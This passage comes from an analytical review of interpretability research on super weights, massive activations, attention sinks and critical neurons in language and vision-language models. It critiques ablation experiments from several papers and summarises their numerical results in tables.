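Multiplying the super weight by its neuron's activation produces an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream, at one token position. Yu and colleagues call this value the super activation. It stays the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrank the super activation by 75%.

To find out how much of the damage comes through this activation, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. This tests an indirect effect, with the weight as the cause and the activation as the intermediate variable. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which by their count recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy.

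That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five remain far below it. If the two matches are copying errors, the other five tests give a better estimate, and on those the recovery is about 31%. The recovery is even smaller when measured by perplexity. Removing the weight raised the log loss on WikiText-2 by 5.36 per token, and restoring the activation reversed 0.52 of that, or about 10%, the same share as on C4.

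The super weight must therefore have some other effect. It also multiplies its neuron's activation at every other token position, and the experiment restored only one value. The restored activation could still be important despite the small recovery, because the model may need both that activation and the other effect.

### From one neuron to the attention heads

Other researchers call these extreme values massive activations and have linked them to attention sinks, where many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, even if that token is irrelevant. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

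Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how the sink forms in Llama-2-7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives an average over several. Averages vary less, so the first token's vector stands out.
2. In the MLP block of layer 1, neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others.
3. This neuron writes into a few entries of the stream, notably entry 2533.
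4. After the normalisation in front of layer 2's attention heads, entry 2533 of the first token's vector is about 263 times as large as the average entry, so the vector is nearly the same for any text, and so is the key computed from it.
5. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key, so they attend to the first token.

Yu and colleagues give the coordinates of Llama-2-7B's super weight as neuron 7890 and entry 2533 of layer 1. This weight connects the neuron in step 2 and the entry in step 3.

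Li and colleagues tested by intervention whether step 1 leads to a sink. They blocked the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink. Amplifying how far that token's attention output departed from the average also created one, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so the sink comes from the departure from the average. Blocking attention and amplifying the departure also created sinks in Llama-3-8B. The evidence for steps 2 to 5 is correlational, based on weights and activations in the running model. Yu and colleagues' removal experiment adds causal evidence for step 3, though from the first Llama-7B.

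The chain also makes the incomplete recovery harder to explain. If the neuron responds almost only to the first token, the super weight should have little effect at other positions, and restoring the one activation should have repaired nearly all the damage. Perhaps the neuron in the older model is less selective. Li and colleagues mention that repeated tokens can also trigger massive activations, because the average of several identical tokens varies as much as a single token.

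GPT-2 produces its sink in a different way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start from the fact that GPT-2's heads add a constant vector b, the query bias, to every query. The attention score from position i to position j therefore includes the term

b · kⱼ,

where kⱼ is the key at position j. This term doesn't depend on i, so if it is large for the first token, every later token attends there. It is large because the first MLP block turns the encoding of position 1 into massive values in a few entries, and those are the entries to which the key weights and query biases respond most.

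They tested each part on 300 short texts and measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the two positions' signals as processed by the first MLP block | 0.035 |
| Swap their unprocessed encodings at the same point | 0.557 |
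| Erase the first token's identity | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights that read the three massive entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights that read three random entries | 0.563 |

This is the best causal evidence for the middle of the chain because the controls show that the massive entries contribute to the sink, while three random entries do not. But the experiment measured attention, not the quality of GPT-2's predictions. The circuit is also specific to this kind of model. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases or without position encodings have sinks too.

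### How much the rest of the model relies on the first token

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the last link, from the first token to task performance. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation appears abruptly in layer 7, and strong sinks follow in the next layer. Because that sequence is only a correlation, they tested for causation by blanking out entries of the first token's vector at the point where attention reads it, in every layer after the massive activation had formed.

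| Share of entries blanked out | Average on five tests | Average after fine-tuning with the entries blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Blanking out the first token's whole vector brought the model to within five points of guessing on four of the five tests. After fine-tuning with the vector still blanked out, it was only about two points below normal. The original model therefore relies on this vector, but fine-tuning lets it do the tests almost as well without it. The partial masks were probably harmless because Shi and colleagues chose the entries by the size of the normalisation weights. Masking the entries with the largest activations did substantial damage.

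Even this dependence did not hold in every case. In a version of the model fine-tuned for mathematics, blanking out the whole vector changed the score on GSM8K from 20.3 to 20.9 and lowered the score on a harder set of problems from 43.0 to 38.3.

Li and colleagues found more evidence that a model can learn to work without the sink. They trained small models of 152 million parameters from scratch with an extra normalisation step that evens out variation between positions. The sinks largely disappeared, and loss on new text was slightly lower than in ordinary models (2.742 compared with 2.781).

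Interventions provide evidence for both ends of the route and some of the links between them, but in different models. A more direct test would remove the super weight, then give the later attention heads their normal keys and values for the first token while leaving everything else damaged. If the model recovered, that would show that the removal does its harm through the sink.

### Three neurons and the capital of France

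Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They first added random noise to the embedded input text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set neurons to zero in that order, one more each time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Six of the models reached this point after three neurons, and the largest number needed was 45. The severity of the failure varied enormously. Zeroing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45 neurons, and its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101. Most of the neurons were outputs of a down-projection, so each is an entry of the vector that an MLP block adds to the stream, which is also where a super weight writes.

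Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 "What is the capital of France?" and masked up to three of its neurons. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with the first neuron masked, 0.46 with the first two masked, and 0.000005 with all three masked. In the last case, "Paris" was the model's 30,698th choice. Qin and colleagues say that masking any critical neuron alone has little effect.

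For two small Llama models they checked this thoroughly by masking all 15 combinations of the four critical neurons.

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

None of these neurons is indispensable. In the 1B model, masking any three raises the log loss by at most 0.33, and masking the fourth as well raises it by 11.4. The results look much more like an OR gate, where any one neuron is nearly enough, than an AND gate, where all are needed. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on input from the others, but then masking one should disable the rest.

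Backups would also explain why ranking neurons by gradient failed, since a unit with a working backup has a small gradient. Masking up to 1,000 neurons chosen that way did only modest damage to three models of about 70 billion parameters.

### What the search leaves untested

For the 70B model, Qin and colleagues report only the cumulative sequence, and at least three explanations would produce it:

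| Explanation | Mask 1, then 1 and 2, then all three | Mask only 3 | Mask only 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three is enough | collapse at the last step | survives | survives |
| Only neuron 3 is critical | collapse at the last step | collapses | collapses |
| Neurons 2 and 3 back each other up | collapse at the last step | survives | collapses |

The small models make the first explanation the most likely, but two more experiments on the 70B model would settle it. This uncertainty is greater for the longer lists. Many of the 45 neurons listed for Qwen2.5-32B may be irrelevant, included only because they ranked above the ones that matter. The search also can't find a smaller set that combines neurons from different parts of the ranking.

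The results are at least stable across texts and related models. In the 70B model, the method found the same three neurons with each of 16 texts in five languages. Masking the neurons found in one version of a model also destroyed the performance of related versions, including those without instruction tuning.

Qin and colleagues leave a possible link to attention sinks for future work. They argue that the neurons are not just outliers in size, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors as the cause but not outlier size, since a neuron can be a huge outlier at any precision.

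In another experiment, they multiplied the critical neurons' activations by different factors instead of setting them to zero. The results suggest that the size of the activations is what matters.

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, distilled DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

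Reversing the activations did far less harm than removing them, although it changes them by twice as much. If the neurons carried information in the usual sense, a reversed signal should be at least as harmful as a missing one. The model's performance seems to depend more on the size of these entries than on their sign. This fits the idea that a massive value dominates normalisation. It fits the attention sink less well, because reversing a massive activation should reverse the first token's key and drive attention away from that token. The sink may therefore be only part of the reason the models collapse.

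If the super activation has the same size at the same position for every prompt, it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation at that position would therefore make one of the most destructive removals on record appear harmless. Zero ablation shows that the model needs this constant, much as it needs its other learned constants, but not that the model's knowledge or reasoning passes through it.

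### Models in which the effect did not appear

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) repeated the removal experiment on ten models and concluded that super weights are not critical in every language model.

| Model | Weights removed | How chosen | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | coordinates from Yu and colleagues | 13.1 | 47,951 |
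| OLMo-7B | 2 | coordinates from Yu and colleagues | 9.6 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | coordinates from Yu and colleagues | 9.5 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | coordinates from Yu and colleagues | 8.1 | too large to measure |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | coordinates from Yu and colleagues | 7.4 | too large to measure |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | largest weights | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | largest weights | 12.2 | 12.2 |

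Removing the largest weights from three further models did not harm them either. The replication therefore confirms the original finding wherever it used the original coordinates. Its tests on the other five models did not address that finding, because Yu and colleagues had already said that the super weight is not the largest weight. Those five models may have super weights that nobody removed. Qin and colleagues made one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, collapse by masking 11 neurons.

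The conclusion may still be right for some of these models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, masking any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity by about 3% at most. Removing a weight that acts through only one of those neurons is unlikely to do much more harm, so this model probably has a critical set but no single critical weight.

How severe the collapse looks also depends on the measure. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the most probable of four fixed answers evidently requires less of the model than writing text does.

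Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B by training only the weights they had classed as most critical. Training 4,096 of them lowered accuracy on the same questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing, while training the same number of random weights in the same layers raised it to 64.2%. The comparison with random weights, which used a single run, suggests that a part can be essential to a model and still be a poor place to change its behavior.

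### Experts and images

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. These "super experts" produce the model's massive activations, and removing them also made the attention sinks collapse. The base version and two later versions of the model have the same super experts.

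This is causal evidence that one removal destroys both the sinks and the performance, but not that losing the sinks causes the loss of performance. A comparison with the last layer gives some support for that link. Extreme outputs from experts there can't create sinks, because no attention heads come after them. When the researchers removed those experts, the model still began sensible solutions to the mathematics problems the paper shows.

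Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after they masked four neurons (down-projection outputs), two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of its 32-layer language model. Masking the same four neurons caused collapse for all ten kinds of object they tested, while masking four random neurons did almost nothing. InstructBLIP collapsed only after they masked 1,000 to 14,400 neurons, depending on the kind of object.

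Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' neurons differently, so their results don't show that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust than LLaVA. For LLaVA they used only the size of the activation, while for InstructBLIP they multiplied this by the gradient, which can miss neurons that have backups. InstructBLIP's language model is a fine-tuned Llama, so it may well have inherited a super weight that this ranking missed.

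In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, everything the language model learns about an image passes through a connecting module. Lu and colleagues had to mask 61–97% of this module's neurons in LLaVA before the descriptions stopped matching the images, but only 0.3–1.6% in InstructBLIP. The language stayed fluent in both cases. The LLaVA result shows that a module can lie on every path from the image and still contain no small set of critical neurons.

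### Unit, path or set?

| Case | Best description | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Super weights that cause collapse alone, as in Llama-7B | critical path: the weight is one edge, and at least part of its effect comes through the activation it creates | evidence that the harm comes mainly from a computation outside this route |
| Attention sink in GPT-2 | critical path for the sink itself; its importance for predictions is untested | a measurement of GPT-2's loss under the same interventions |
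| Four neurons in each small Llama model | critical set of mutual backups | little, since the researchers tested every combination |
| Three neurons in the 70B model | probably a critical set | a collapse after masking the third neuron alone |
| Three super experts | critical set, probably at the start of a critical path | a collapse after removing one of them |
| Four neurons in LLaVA | critical set, perhaps larger than necessary | tests of smaller combinations |
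| InstructBLIP, and the models that lost only their largest weights | undecided | a search that starts from extreme activations |

Several models contain a super weight, a single weight without which they cannot produce coherent text. These models therefore contain a single unit that everything depends on, if one weight counts as a unit and "everything" means producing coherent text. But none of these experiments found a single neuron that performs the computations behind all of a model's abilities. The closest candidate is neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B, which performs the simple task of distinguishing the first token from the rest. It is important because many later attention heads depend on the result.
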